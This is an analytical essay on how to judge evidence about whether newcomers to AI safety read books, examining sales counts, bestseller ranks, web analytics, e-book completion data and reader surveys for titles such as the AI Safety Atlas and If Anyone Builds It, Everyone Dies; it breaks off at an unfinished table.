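# Do newcomers to AI safety read books? The evidence and how to judge it

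## Who counts as a newcomer, and what counts as reading a book

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing large-scale harm. People come to it from a textbook, a book for general readers, a course's list of links, forum posts, videos, or a long conversation with someone already in the field. Anyone considering writing, translating, funding or assigning a book for these newcomers is counting on them to read it. In 2025, the small team behind the *AI Safety Atlas*, an online textbook, asked donors for between €47,000 and €183,000 on its page on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants. The lower amount would cover six months of revisions, and the higher a year's work with five translations. The same money could pay for a better list of links, or for people to lead discussions of an existing list.

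### A literature of posts and papers

Definitions of AI safety vary in scope. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers technical work meant to stop future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects, and leaves out misuse and policy. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, includes both in his textbook, along with arms races and corporate governance.

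On either definition, researchers have written few books and many short pieces. For *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) gathered what they could find on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Their collection included 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum (a curated site where researchers publish and comment on each other's work), 1,326 pieces from blogs and personal websites, 707 preprints, and 23 books. Books make up about 0.4% of the roughly 6,000 items. Their share of the words would be far higher, since one book can hold as much text as dozens of posts, and the collection included only books whose full text was publicly available. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues attribute the prevalence of short pieces to speed. Researchers trade ideas through posts, talks, half-public notes and instant messages as well as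 formal papers, which leaves the literature scattered and makes it hard for newcomers to find their bearings.

The AI safety literature has grown beyond what any newcomer will read. Kirchner and colleagues found that output on the forum and the main preprint server rose from under 20 articles a year to over 400 between 2017 and 2022. The *Shallow review*, which Arb Research compiled partly to help new researchers orient themselves, is mostly a list of lists, with 800 links. A forum post, *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, describes a database of close to 4,000 papers. Blog posts are underrepresented in it, and its compiler doubts that most of the papers are substantive. Someone therefore has to choose what newcomers read, and the selection can be a curated reading list (a chosen and ordered set of links to posts, papers, videos and excerpts) or a book.

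The case for the book starts from the trouble people have when they go straight to the posts. In the forum post *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field*, the writer remembers being confused by posts that assumed a background in some research agenda, and clearing up the confusion mainly by talking to people. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who teaches AI safety at the École Normale Supérieure (ENS) in France and co-writes the Atlas, made a similar complaint in an earlier application on Manifund. He said that students usually have to follow further links to make sense of a single link on a syllabus. Segerie and his co-writers were asking for money to write a textbook that would fix this, so the complaint needs some discounting. But the forum writer describes much the same trouble and had no evident stake in a textbook.

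A book-length treatment is a single continuous work of book size on AI safety, in print or online. Online works count because some writers publish that way so they can keep revising, as the Atlas team does. Jesse Hoogland and Aaliya Manji, who edit another planned online textbook, also chose this approach. They admit in their undated *Preface* that a bad textbook in a young field could fix the wrong definitions and questions in place. Books also go out of date. According to AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, the best-known early book on AI safety came out before deep learning took over AI research, so it doesn't cover large language models.

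### Four kinds of newcomer

A newcomer is someone in roughly the first year of serious contact with the field. This excludes most buyers of a bestseller, who read about AI out of general interest and don't go on to work in the field, and the researcher who picks up a famous book out of curiosity in her sixth year. Sales figures include both, but their purchases are little help to a funder who wants to know how people enter the field.

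The self-learner works alone and chooses what to read. A book should suit them, since it supplies the order and background that a collection of posts lacks, but nothing stops them from quitting early. Self-learners may also be the most numerous kind of newcomer. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which publishes the Atlas, reports on its *Impact* page about 150 students at universities that use the text, 550 or more people in training programmes, and about 7,300 independent learners and students a year, though the last figure is a projection from web analytics and the least certain of the three.

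When the newcomer is a university student, the instructor first chooses the text. Segerie and his co-writers reported on Manifund that his course at ENS enrolled 100 machine-learning master's students in one year, so one instructor can assign a text to that many people at once. Whether the students then read it probably depends more on the exam than on how well the text is written.

Training programmes are fellowships, bootcamps and facilitated online courses outside a university degree, and they have limited hours. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the curriculum of an eight-week introductory reading group, sets no work outside the weekly meetings, so a whole book cannot fit. By contrast, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) announces a nine-week course built around the center's own textbook, with small-group discussion, readings and lecture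 videos, at around five hours a week. The textbook's main text is 494 printed pages, so a participant would need to read about 55 pages a week, on top of the meetings, to finish it during the course.

The fourth kind is the researcher changing fields, who often has years of machine learning experience and little patience for an introduction to it. In a small 2022 pilot, Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed introductory safety materials to 28 researchers, chosen at random from those with papers at three leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers preferred technical pieces for a machine-learning audience to philosophical ones. This is only weak evidence against giving them a philosopher's book, because Gates and Burns chose mostly short readings and did not test books. Reading may not be this group's main route into AI safety. Gates also interviewed 97 AI researchers about risks from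 advanced AI, and *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* reports that, five or six months later, 51% said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Changing a belief is a much smaller step than changing a career, but a book would still have to be compared with such a conversation as well as with a list of posts.

These kinds of newcomer overlap. A physics student may read a bestseller at home, join a campus reading group in the autumn and take a credit course the year after. It still matters which setting a figure comes from, because a high completion rate in a course with an exam is no evidence that self-learners finish the same book.

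### The books

Seven books come up repeatedly in the evidence. Five are trade books, meaning books for general readers sold through bookshops:

- Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, sets out how machines might come to exceed human intelligence and why that could threaten human survival.
- *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, explains the problem of keeping powerful AI compatible with people and proposes machines that learn what people want by interacting with them.
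- *The Alignment Problem* (2020), by the writer Brian Christian, surveys the difficulties of alignment from the side of machine learning.
- *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, is about threats to humanity's survival in general, with AI as one among several.
- Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that anyone who builds superhuman AI with present methods will cause human extinction, and its two authors hope to rally "key decision-makers and regular people".

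Two are safety textbooks, which their authors wrote for teaching:

- Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), the CAIS textbook, covers AI risk with tools from engineering, economics and other disciplines, for readers who need no technical background.
- CeSIA's *AI Safety Atlas* is a free online text of more than 600 pages and nine chapters, whose core is for students who want technical depth.

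Whether a book is a trade book or a textbook is a poor guide to its difficulty. AISafety.info groups *Superintelligence* with the CAIS textbook among books that may take much more time, and recommends *Human Compatible* and *The Alignment Problem* as introductions for people with no prior knowledge. It also lists *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015), a compendium of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky. A survey respondent who says "I read a book" may mean this compendium, and it is debatable whether it counts as a book or a very long reading list.

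### From buying a book to crediting it

"Read" covers several different events, and each leaves a different kind of trace.

| Stage | What the newcomer has done | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Bought, downloaded, borrowed or received a copy | Sales, downloads, loans, giveaway counts | Most buyers of a trade book are not newcomers |
| Opening | Looked inside | Visits to an online text, e-reader records | A visit can last ten seconds |
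| Partial reading | Read some of it | Visits by chapter, end-of-chapter forms | Only people who reach the end of a chapter see its form |
| Completion | Read the book, or the part assigned, to the end | Quizzes, course records, readers' own reports | Readers may overstate what they finished |
| Later credit | Named the book as a reason for being in the field | Surveys of people in the field | Those who read it and left do not answer |

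The numbers at the top of the table are the easiest to collect and the least relevant to what a funder wants to know. Later credit, at the bottom, is subject to survivorship bias, because surveys of only the people who stayed in the field miss readers whom the same book bored or put off. A book can also be credited either as someone's first exposure to the ideas or as an involvement factor, something that mattered for their getting involved whenever they came across it. A student who heard of AI risk from a video and decided to work on it after reading Russell would name a different source depending on the survey question. Credit also builds up slowly. *Superintelligence* has had twelve years to gather it and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has had one, so a straight comparison of mentions favours the older book.

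Adoption means that a course or programme assigns a book as required or main reading. It is separate from these stages because it records what an organiser did. According to CeSIA's guidance for course providers, courses that use the Atlas commonly ask participants who want a certificate to attend 80% of sessions, read the textbook and submit a final project. Organisers can check attendance and project submission more easily than reading, and a reading requirement is no evidence that participants read the book.

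What counts as finishing a book depends on the book. Hendrycks calls his textbook "skimmable and somewhat modular" and invites readers to pick their chapters. A student who reads the three of its eight chapters that a course assigns has completed the reading by the teacher's standard. On Manifund, Segerie and his co-writers said they planned a one-page summary for each chapter of the Atlas and a paragraph for each section, with proofs and code in appendices. Someone who read only the nine chapter summaries could claim to have read the Atlas after nine pages. Selective reading works less well for a trade book with a single argument. Yudkowsky and Soares take 272 pages to go from theory through an extinction scenario to what survival would require, so a reader who stops a third of the way in has missed much of what they wanted to say.

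Some people learn a book's contents without reading the book. Hendrycks offers a free, abridged and updated version of his textbook as a three-module course on Coursera, an online teaching platform. Taking the course is not reading the textbook, so counting its students as readers makes the total too high. A funder who cares only that the ideas spread may still want to count them, and should decide whether to do so before looking at any figures.

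### Compete, complement or bypass

Newcomers might read a book and still learn nothing they wouldn't have learned from links. Suppose an organiser gives a book to half of a cohort that is already working through a reading list. If books compete with lists and posts, the people given the book will open it and read fewer of the links than the other half. If books complement lists and posts, they will open the book and read at least as many links as the other half. If newcomers bypass books, most of the people given one won't open it.

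The evidence so far doesn't make that comparison. In a Manifund application, Segerie and his co-writers reported that students who could choose between one organised text and the links of AI Safety Fundamentals, a widely copied curriculum from the course provider BlueDot Impact, overwhelmingly chose the text. They gave no counts, and they had written the text themselves. Because the students were choosing one or the other, the result also doesn't show what they would read if they had both. In the same application, the team hoped that BlueDot's course would adopt the Atlas as its textbook. Its 2025 Manifund funding page instead described the Atlas as a complement to BlueDot's curated links and to the CAIS textbook. Both hopes are reasonable, but the team supported neither with a measurement of what students read when they had both.

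Timing could change the answer for the same person. A self-learner who finishes *Human Compatible* over the summer may get more out of a programme's links in October, because she already has the background the posts assume. If the organiser gives her the book in week three, she has to fit it into the same few hours as the links.

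## Counting copies, downloads and translations

Publishers, bestseller lists, libraries and websites count acquisitions by different rules. A sales figure can include copies that shops haven't delivered yet, and a download figure can include eight downloads by one student. Anyone comparing two books, or a book with a course, first has to find out how each number was counted.

### Publishers' claims and tracked sales

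In June 2026 the publisher Simon & Schuster announced that *Regime Change*, a book about Donald Trump's presidency, had sold more than 300,000 units in its first week. Hershberger (2026), in *‘Regime Change’ Sells 300K Units in First Week*, reported that this total covered every format in the US, plus preorders and orders that retailers could not yet fill. She also reported just under 78,000 hardcover sales from BookScan, a sales-tracking service run by the data company Circana. The publisher's number is nearly four times as large, but both can be correct because they count different things. A publisher can also quote copies in print, which for *Regime Change* would have been 360,000 after a reprint. Shops return what they don't sell, so some of those copies may never reach a buyer.

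BookScan counts sales of printed books. According to Publishers Weekly (2025), a trade magazine that bases its bestseller lists on BookScan, the data come from independent and chain bookshops, wholesalers and independent distributors across the country. The count therefore leaves out e-books, audiobooks, foreign sales and copies that an organisation buys directly from the publisher to hand out.

People also misread tracked totals. In *No, Most Books Don't Sell Only a Dozen Copies*, Willison relays the writer Lincoln Michel's correction of the claim that most published books sell only 99 copies. That number came from one year's sales of every book in BookScan's system, not lifetime sales. By the same method, *Superintelligence* could look like a failure in 2026, however many copies it sold in 2014. A sales figure is usable only if we know which formats, territory and dates it covers.

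### What a bestseller rank measures

A bestseller rank compares a book only with others that week, so the same rank can reflect different numbers of copies sold. Publishers Weekly prints BookScan's count beside each title. Its list of early October 2025 shows 3,694 copies for the book in 25th place, 46% more than the 2,530 shown for 25th place on another list from the same year.

The *New York Times* list, which publishers cite on covers, is harder to interpret, particularly because of bulk orders. Michigan Public (2019) reported that the paper does not reveal its method beyond saying that it analyses sales from a wide range of retailers. Electric Literature's *Are Conservative Titles Using Shady Tricks to Get Onto the Bestseller List?* quotes a *Times* statement that its editors decide whether to include group and bulk purchases. When they do, a small dagger appears beside the title. The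 article also describes how buyers avoid detection by finding out which independent bookshops report to the *Times* and placing orders there that are large enough to matter but small enough to escape notice, so a missing dagger doesn't rule out organised buying.

A funder interested in newcomers, though, has some reason to keep bulk orders in the count. Thirty copies bought by a campus group for a reading group may reach more newcomers than thirty copies sold separately at an airport.

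Preorders also distort sales rankings, because they concentrate months of demand in one week. Soares (2025), in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, told readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people in AI safety write, that preorders count towards first-week sales, which set the rank. Early preorders also influence how many copies the publisher prints, and so how much stock shops hold and how prominently they display it. A high first-week rank followed by a quick disappearance may only mean that a book's existing supporters all ordered early.

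Ranks within a shop's categories are even weaker evidence. In 2026, the newsletter Obsolete announced that its writer's new book of the same name had sold out at retailers and that the Kindle edition was the top new release in Technology. The announcement included no copy counts, and a shop that orders only a few copies can sell out after a few sales.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* after a year

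The book went on sale in the United States on 16 September 2025. Both its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns to halt the development of superhuman AI. In its spring newsletter, MIRI (2026) says the book placed eighth and seventh on *New York Times* lists shortly after release. It was eighth in hardcover nonfiction and seventh in combined print and e-book nonfiction, so the two ranks don't show the book climbing.

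MIRI worked hard for those places. In his May 2025 post, Soares passed on the advice that 10,000 preorders would give the book a good chance of making the list and 20,000 would be a big deal. In September, MIRI reminded supporters in *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* that the first week mattered a lot, and suggested buying a few copies as Christmas gifts. MIRI later thanked the community and wrote that without its help the book might never have made the list.

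Some of the sales behind the rank therefore came from people who already knew the arguments. One commenter under Soares's post had preordered the book, looked forward to reading it, and called the purchase a very cheap way to gain some influence over the future. Another had hardly followed AI since GPT-3, had heard of the book from a terrified friend, and wanted a digital copy that same day. The *Times* would count a purchase by either of them the same way, but only the second commenter resembles a newcomer.

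MIRI's updates of December 2025, March 2026 and June 2026 don't say how many copies the book sold. MIRI (2025) told donors that the book would bring it no net income and that producing and promoting it had cost far more than it had earned. MIRI published neither the cost nor the income, so readers can't work out the number of copies from them. The book needed donors even though it reached the bestseller list, which matters to anyone who hopes that a trade book will pay for itself.

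By contrast, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports that *The AI Doc*, a documentary in which two MIRI staff members appear, sold around 80,000 cinema tickets in its first ten days. Ticket sales are better evidence than book sales of what people took in, because most people who buy a ticket sit through the film.

Manifold's *How many copies of Yudkowsky and Soares' book will be sold* offers a forecast in place of a count. People bet play money on the book's worldwide sales in its first year. While betting was open, traders put 78% on a total between 20,000 and 99,999 copies and 18% on one between 100,000 and 499,999. The page also displayed an "expected" figure of 201,991, which is an average and not the most likely outcome. Very large totals raise this average even though traders thought them unlikely. Outcomes above a million copies got only 2% but contribute roughly 70,000 copies to it. The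 78% is more useful, though it only reflects what a group of bettors believed.

One trader on Manifold used a common shortcut, estimating sales from the number of reader ratings. An earlier book by Soares had 253 ratings on the book review site Goodreads. Assuming twenty sales per rating, the trader estimated about 5,000 copies, but thought this was probably too high because Soares's existing audience reviews books more readily than most people do. Any AI safety book with a devoted following likewise gets more ratings per sale than most books, and nobody outside the publisher knows how many more.

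Free copies and new editions also complicate the total. On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky and Soares announced that they were giving away 1,000 e-books, and invited people to send one to themselves, a relative or a friend. A person who accepts a free e-book has committed less than a buyer has, so it makes sense to report these copies separately. Their publisher also lists a British paperback at £12.99, and a New Zealand bookseller gave its release date as 17 September 2026. Trade publishers routinely bring out a paperback about a year after the hardcover, so this edition doesn't indicate unusual demand.

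### The older trade books

Dated sales and translation totals for *Superintelligence*, *Human Compatible* and *The Alignment Problem* are hard to find, though some may have been published. A trader on Manifold put first-year sales of *Superintelligence* at around 50,000 to 100,000 copies, and gave the same range for *Life 3.0*, a book on the future of AI by the physicist Max Tegmark. The trader cited no source, so a funder shouldn't rely on the figure.

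The publishers have the actual sales figures, and a BookScan subscriber could look up American print sales. Yearly figures would be more useful than a lifetime total, which favours older books, as counts of later credit do, and combines people who bought *Superintelligence* in 2014 with people entering the field now. For someone deciding whether to assign *Superintelligence* this autumn, the last two years of sales are more informative than the first ten.

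### What a translation shows

According to MIRI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was available in Spanish, Italian, Bulgarian, Dutch, Korean, Portuguese and Japanese by the end of June 2026. MIRI expected German, Mandarin and other editions later in the year.

A foreign publisher normally pays for the rights, the translator and the printing, so each edition is evidence that someone who knows that market expected enough buyers to justify the expense, though sales may have fallen short. On the day the English edition came out, MIRI said that translations were already under way, so at least some publishers had committed before they could see how the original sold. A second printing would be better evidence of demand, because by then a publisher knows how the first sold.

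The number of languages is also a poor measure of reach. Spanish and Bulgarian each add one to the total, although Spanish has several hundred million speakers and Bulgarian fewer than ten million. Some translations may also bring in few new readers. Many educated Dutch people read English comfortably, so some buyers of the Dutch edition might otherwise have bought the original. A Japanese or Korean edition probably reaches more people who would never have tried the book in English. Whether they then become newcomers to AI safety depends partly on what else they can read, since most of the posts and courses they would turn to next are in English.

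When a donor pays for a translation, its existence no longer suggests that a publisher expected it to sell. If donors funded the five translations the Atlas team has requested money for, that would show that they expected readers in those languages, but not that anyone had risked money on sales. Donors may also have aims other than attracting newcomers. MIRI describes a global audience for its book as a first step towards the political will for international coordination, and a translation could serve that purpose well without bringing anyone into the field.

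### One textbook in several forms

Free books avoid some of these problems but create others. The CAIS textbook is free to read on its own website, on arXiv (a server where researchers post papers) and in OAPEN (an online library of open-access books). On the website, Hendrycks also points readers to printed copies from the academic publisher Taylor & Francis and an audiobook on Spotify. The home page gives no count of readers, downloads or plays. Each host could produce its own figure, but each would count the same person differently.

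| Form | What the host can count | How one person counts more than once |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook website | Visitors and visits | Reads on a laptop and a phone |
| arXiv copy | Downloads | Downloads the file again after losing it |
| OAPEN copy | Downloads | Downloads it here as well as from arXiv |
| Taylor & Francis | Copies sold, chapter downloads | Takes the chapters as separate files |
| Spotify audiobook | Plays or listeners | Comes back to it on several days |

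A student might open the first chapter on her laptop and later on her phone, download the whole book from OAPEN and three separate chapters from the publisher's site, and listen to ten minutes of the audiobook. Adding up visitors, downloads and listeners would count her seven times, even if she never finished a chapter.

Taylor & Francis lists the eight chapters of Hendrycks's book as separate files, so 4,000 chapter downloads could come from 4,000 people who took one chapter each or from 500 people who took all eight. COUNTER, the code of practice by which publishers and libraries report online use, partly addresses this with "unique title requests", which count a book once per session however many chapters a person downloads. A funder who asks for download figures should ask for that measure by name.

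Removing repeats within each host still leaves the overlap between hosts. Suppose that the website had 4,000 different readers in a year, OAPEN 2,000 and the audiobook 1,000. If everyone who used OAPEN or the audiobook also used the website, the textbook reached 4,000 people. If no one used more than one form, it reached 7,000. In general, when n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of different people using each form, the total number of people N satisfies

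max(n₁, n₂, …) ≤ N ≤ n₁ + n₂ + …

Better analytics at any single host won't narrow that range. Asking a sample of readers which forms they used would.

Sales of the printed textbook are easy to undercount as well. Publishers give each format of a book its own ISBN, the number shops and BookScan use to identify it. The OAPEN record for the Hendrycks textbook lists four ISBNs, and the textbook's website cites a fifth, so someone who looks up only one may miss most of the sales. Sharing also leads to undercounting, because when an instructor downloads the file and posts it on a course page for a whole class, it counts as one download from the host.

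Library holdings are another possible measure. Union catalogues such as WorldCat show how many libraries own a book or offer access to it, but not how often people borrow it, and they count a library with ten copies once. For a printed trade book, a holding at least means that a librarian spent money on it expecting people to borrow it. An open-access textbook is free, and libraries can add records for free e-books by the thousand, so the CAIS textbook could have several hundred holdings without any librarian having chosen it. Loan records would be much better evidence, where libraries are willing to release them.

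The number of audiobook plays depends on how many seconds of listening the platform counts as a play. The number of different listeners and their median listening time would be more useful. If the typical listener to a textbook of this length stops after twenty minutes, few people have read the book this way, even if it has many plays.

### The Atlas's 7,300 readers

The *AI Safety Atlas* has the most specific readership claim of any book here, a projection of about 7,300 independent learners and students a year. CeSIA labels all of them "Independent Readers" on its *Impact* page. If those students include the roughly 700 people a year whom CeSIA also counts at universities and in training programmes, adding the two figures counts those 700 twice.

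Analytics software does not record readers. It records sessions and visitors:

- A session is one stretch of activity on a site. Many tools close it after 30 minutes without a click, so a student who breaks for lunch starts another.
- A visitor is a browser that the software recognises, usually by means of a small file called a cookie. One person with a phone and a laptop is two visitors, and several people who share a library computer may be one.
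- A reader is a person who has read some stated amount. To estimate readers from analytics, somebody has to choose a threshold, such as ten minutes on a chapter.

CeSIA does not state which of these it started from or what period it projected from, and the answer could change the result several-fold. The figure of 7,300 is exactly 20 times 365, so CeSIA may have multiplied an average of 20 visitors a day by the days in a year. If so, someone who read the nine chapters on nine different days would count nine times, and if everyone read like that, the 7,300 would be about 800 people. If CeSIA instead multiplied a monthly figure of about 600 visitors by twelve, a person who spread the book over three months would count three times. If it started from the visitors of a whole year, repeats would matter much less, but the total would still include everyone who arrived from a search engine and left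 within ten seconds.

Other errors lead to undercounting. Analytics software misses the many people who block it or refuse cookies. Others save a chapter and read it offline. If the site's traffic has grown, a projection from an early month would be too low. CeSIA also mentions unprompted thanks from readers in several countries, which is decent evidence that independent readers exist, but not of how many there are.

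The projection is probably more than a year old, because the page describes a course in India as starting in mid-2025. CeSIA could now replace it with an actual twelve-month count. For others to check the count, CeSIA would have to publish the start and end dates, the number of visitors with automated traffic removed, and its definition of a visitor. It would also need to separate people who came through a course's links from people who found the site on their own. The most informative addition would be how many visitors spent at least ten minutes on each chapter, reported separately for all nine. If 3,000 people spent that long on the first chapter and 150 on the last, a funder would learn far more from those two numbers than from the yearly total.

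## How much of a book its owners read

E-book software can log how far each reader of a trade book gets, much like the chapter counts that the Atlas team could publish for its website. Printed books leave no such record, so a funder estimating how many people finish one has to use rates from e-books or rougher signs, such as highlighted passages, attendance at a reading group, or what readers remember.

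All these methods produce a fraction, and people often compare fractions with different denominators. Say 1,000 people download a book, 500 open it and 150 reach the end. The completion rate is 30% of the people who opened the book but 15% of the people who own it. In general,

finishers ÷ owners = (openers ÷ owners) × (finishers ÷ openers)

E-book companies tend to publish only the last term, which is the more flattering one.

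### What e-readers record

Shops such as Amazon can see how far their customers read, but they share little of this data. Many of the published figures come from Jellybooks, a London company that tests books for publishers. Jellybooks gives people free e-books containing tracking code, and in return they click a button at the end of each chapter to send the company their reading data (BigDATAwire, 2016). According to Jane Friedman's *Reader Analytics from Jellybooks*, the company has tested hundreds of titles this way, with thousands of readers.

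Jellybooks plots the data as a "completion graph", which shows how a book loses readers from chapter to chapter. A Jellybooks article, which Publetariat reposted as *Start Strong or Lose Your Readers*, says the graph suits novels because people read them straight through. The share of readers who reach the end varies widely between books. ArtsJournal's *You’re Way More Likely To At Least Open A Book You Bought* quotes a summary of e-book data in which some books keep 70 to 90% of their readers, well above the norm, and others keep 20 to 40%.

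Jellybooks' rates are probably too high for ordinary book owners. *Completion Rate* says that Jellybooks counts only people who send it reading data, which leaves out anyone who downloads a book and never starts it. Jellybooks also sends people who haven't started two emails encouraging them to, which hardback buyers don't get. The count may also miss some early quitters. If the e-book sends data only when the reader clicks a button at the end of a chapter, someone who gives up on page five never sends any.

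The volunteers are also unusual in that 80% are women, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Yes, men and women even read differently*. That alone may not distort the completion rate much, because Jellybooks found that men and women finish books at nearly identical rates. But the men who quit do so earlier. Many AI safety books probably have mostly male readers, so just as many readers may quit, but before they have read much of the argument.

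Publishers Weekly's *Can Publishers Take Advantage of Reader Data* reports much lower rates, from a panel discussion that included data from Scribd, an e-book subscription service. Only about 5% of Scribd users who opened a health or fitness book for a new year's resolution finished it, against about 30% for romance. Scribd subscribers can open and abandon books at no extra charge, whereas Jellybooks volunteers have agreed to take part in a test. On the same panel, Michael Tamblyn, then president of the e-book company Kobo, said that more readers finish their e-books in Europe and that Americans are the "most fickle". If so, someone paying for a German or Italian translation can expect a slightly higher completion rate than the American one.

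None of these rates is for an AI safety book. Scribd's health readers are the closest comparison because they chose nonfiction, but people open a fitness book for a plan to follow and *Human Compatible* for an argument. A fair starting estimate is that 5% to 40% of the people who open a trade book on AI safety will finish it. A funder who hears a confident single number should ask which book it came from.

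### The Hawking index

Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, devised a way to guess at completion without any logs. Amazon used to show, on a book's Kindle page, the five passages that readers had highlighted most. Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read* quotes his recipe, which is to average the page numbers of those five passages and divide by the length of the book:

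HI = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅) ÷ 5P

Here p₁ to p₅ are the page numbers and P is the number of pages in the whole book. Ellenberg reasoned that the highlights could fall anywhere if readers get to the end, but will bunch near the front if most give up early. He said in a WDIY radio interview, *Tracking The World's Famous Most Unread Books* (2014), that he had named the index after Stephen Hawking, whose *A Brief History of Time* was a huge bestseller.

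Donna Tartt's novel *The Goldfinch* scored 98.5%, *The Great Gatsby* 28.3%, and Michael Lewis's *Flash Boys*, about high-speed trading, 21.7%. Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* scored lowest. The Christian Science Monitor's *Which are the most unread books of 2014?* quotes Ellenberg explaining that the last of the book's five top highlights was on page 26 of almost 700, which caps its score at about 4%.

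Newspapers took this to mean that hardly anyone had read Piketty. But The Conversation's *Is Piketty's Capital in the Twenty-First Century really the most unread bestseller* points out that Ellenberg had called the index "not remotely scientific" and meant it as entertainment. If everyone finished a book and its highlights were spread evenly, it would score about 50%, so the 98.5% for *The Goldfinch* can't be a share of readers and more likely reflects very quotable pages at the end.

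Low scores are just as hard to interpret. A book might have 1,000 readers, of whom 600 stop after the first chapter and 400 finish. If one in ten readers who reach a good sentence highlights it, a good sentence in the first chapter gets 100 highlights and an equally good one later gets 40. If the first chapter has five good sentences, they become the book's five most highlighted passages, and the index comes out at 2 or 3% even though 40% of readers finished the book. Textbooks would score especially low, since they put their definitions at the front and students highlight definitions.

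### Page visits and reading groups

An online textbook such as the Atlas can count visits to each chapter, but dividing the last chapter's visitors by the first's gives a completion rate only if the last chapter's visitors also read the first. If 3,000 people read the first chapter and 150 read the last, but 100 of those 150 came to the last from a search engine and never read the first, only 50 read both. Tracking each browser from chapter to chapter would fix much of this, but it would miss people who switch devices.

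Reading group organisers can count how many people turn up each week. MIRI ran a group for *Superintelligence* on LessWrong, with weekly discussion posts starting on 15 September 2014. The announcement, *Superintelligence reading group*, lists 29 sessions at about half a chapter a week, so a member who kept to the schedule would have finished at the end of March 2015.

A group that spreads *Superintelligence* over 29 weeks will lose most of its members unless almost all of them return each week. If a fraction r of members returns each week, the fraction of the original group left in week k is r^(k−1). With 95% returning each week, an eight-week group still has 70% of its members in the last session, but a 29-week group has only 24%. To keep half its members until week 29, a group would need nearly 98% to return each week. Real groups probably lose people faster at the start and more slowly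 later, as books do, but members of a 29-week group still have 28 chances to leave.

The page for the opening discussion, which KatjaGrace posted as *Superintelligence Reading Group* (2014), shows 233 comments. Comparing that with the count for week 29 would show how much the discussion shrank, but not how many people had stopped reading. A few people wrote many of the comments. Sixteen named accounts wrote 36 of the first 40, and the other four comments no longer show a name. One of the sixteen was Paul Christiano, who was already working on alignment, so not all the commenters were newcomers.

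People could also comment without reading the book. The organiser summarised each week's pages and invited people who had no time for the book to join in anyway. Others presumably read every chapter and never commented. Meeting attendance is an unreliable measure of reading for the same reason, though to a lesser degree, because some people come for the company without having read, and others stop following the timetable and finish the book alone.

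### The Sequences

The best direct figures on how much people read of a long text associated with AI safety are for the Sequences, Yudkowsky's series of essays that later became *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. The essays are mostly about clear thinking and are free to read online. *2022 Survey Results*, which reports a survey of LessWrong users, gives 184 answers to a question about how much of the Sequences respondents had read.

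| Amount read | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All or nearly all | 73 | 39.7% |
| About 75% | 30 | 16.3% |
| About 50% | 24 | 13.0% |
| About 25% | 8 | 4.3% |
| Some, but less than 25% | 24 | 13.0% |
| All or nearly all of the highlights | 6 | 3.3% |
| Knew of them, never looked | 16 | 8.7% |
| Had never heard of them | 3 | 1.6% |

Excluding the 19 people who had never looked at the Sequences, 44% had read all or nearly all of them. That would be a high share even for an ordinary book, and the Sequences are several times as long. Later rounds of the survey gave similar results, at 38% of 552 answers in 2023 and 41% of 270 in 2024, again counting everyone who answered.

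In the 2011 round, which had 1,090 respondents, the figure was only 23%. Yudkowsky had written most of the essays by 2009, so people in 2011 had had less time to read them. A bigger survey may also reach more casual users, although the 2023 round had three times as many respondents as the 2022 round and nearly the same result.

The 40% doesn't apply to newcomers who open the Sequences today. Of the 171 people who told the 2022 survey how long they had been in the community, only 19 had been there for a year or less, and the median was five years. More than a quarter of respondents had written at least one post that reached the site's front page. The respondents were mostly people who had stayed, and finishing the Sequences may be part of why they did.

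The distortion can be very large. Suppose 5,000 people start the Sequences and 500 finish, so the true completion rate is 10%. If half of the finishers but only 5% of the quitters are still on LessWrong five years later, a survey would reach 250 finishers and 225 quitters, giving a completion rate of 53%. To get a usable rate, somebody would have to survey people when they start and again a year later, including those who have stopped visiting the site.

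People may also misremember how much they read. Someone who read most of the essays in 2015 may honestly tick "all or nearly all" in 2022. That person could also say they had answered honestly and accurately, as did all 179 people who replied to that question in the survey.

### Asking people who got a free copy

Book giveaways make it easier to follow up with people who later lose interest, because the giver can keep a list of everyone who took a book. The career advice charity 80,000 Hours and various student groups have given away books, but published figures on how many recipients finished an AI safety book are hard to find.

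The main weakness of any follow-up survey is that some people don't reply. Yudkowsky and Soares offered 1,000 e-books on their book's first anniversary. If someone surveyed the 1,000 recipients and 120 of the 200 who replied said they had finished the book, the rate among the replies would be 60%. The true rate could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the other 800 finished, to 92%, if all of them did. More generally, if n people got the book, r replied and f of those finished, the true share lies between f/n and (f + n − r)/n. It is probably nearer the lower end, because people who enjoyed a book are more willing to answer questions about it than people who feel guilty about not finishing it.

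The date of the survey matters too. A survey after three weeks catches people halfway through, and one after two years relies on memory.

ArtsJournal reports that buyers are more likely to open a book that cost more, but that may be because people pay high prices only for books they already want to read. Charging students £10 for the CAIS textbook instead of giving it away wouldn't necessarily make more of them read it, and it would stop some of them from taking it.

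### From 10,000 copies to readers

A funder who knows that a trade book sold 10,000 copies can still put rough limits on how many newcomers finished it. Each rate in the table applies to the people left from the row above. Only the finishing rates were measured, and those measurements come from other books.

| Stage | Low | High | Left over from 10,000 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
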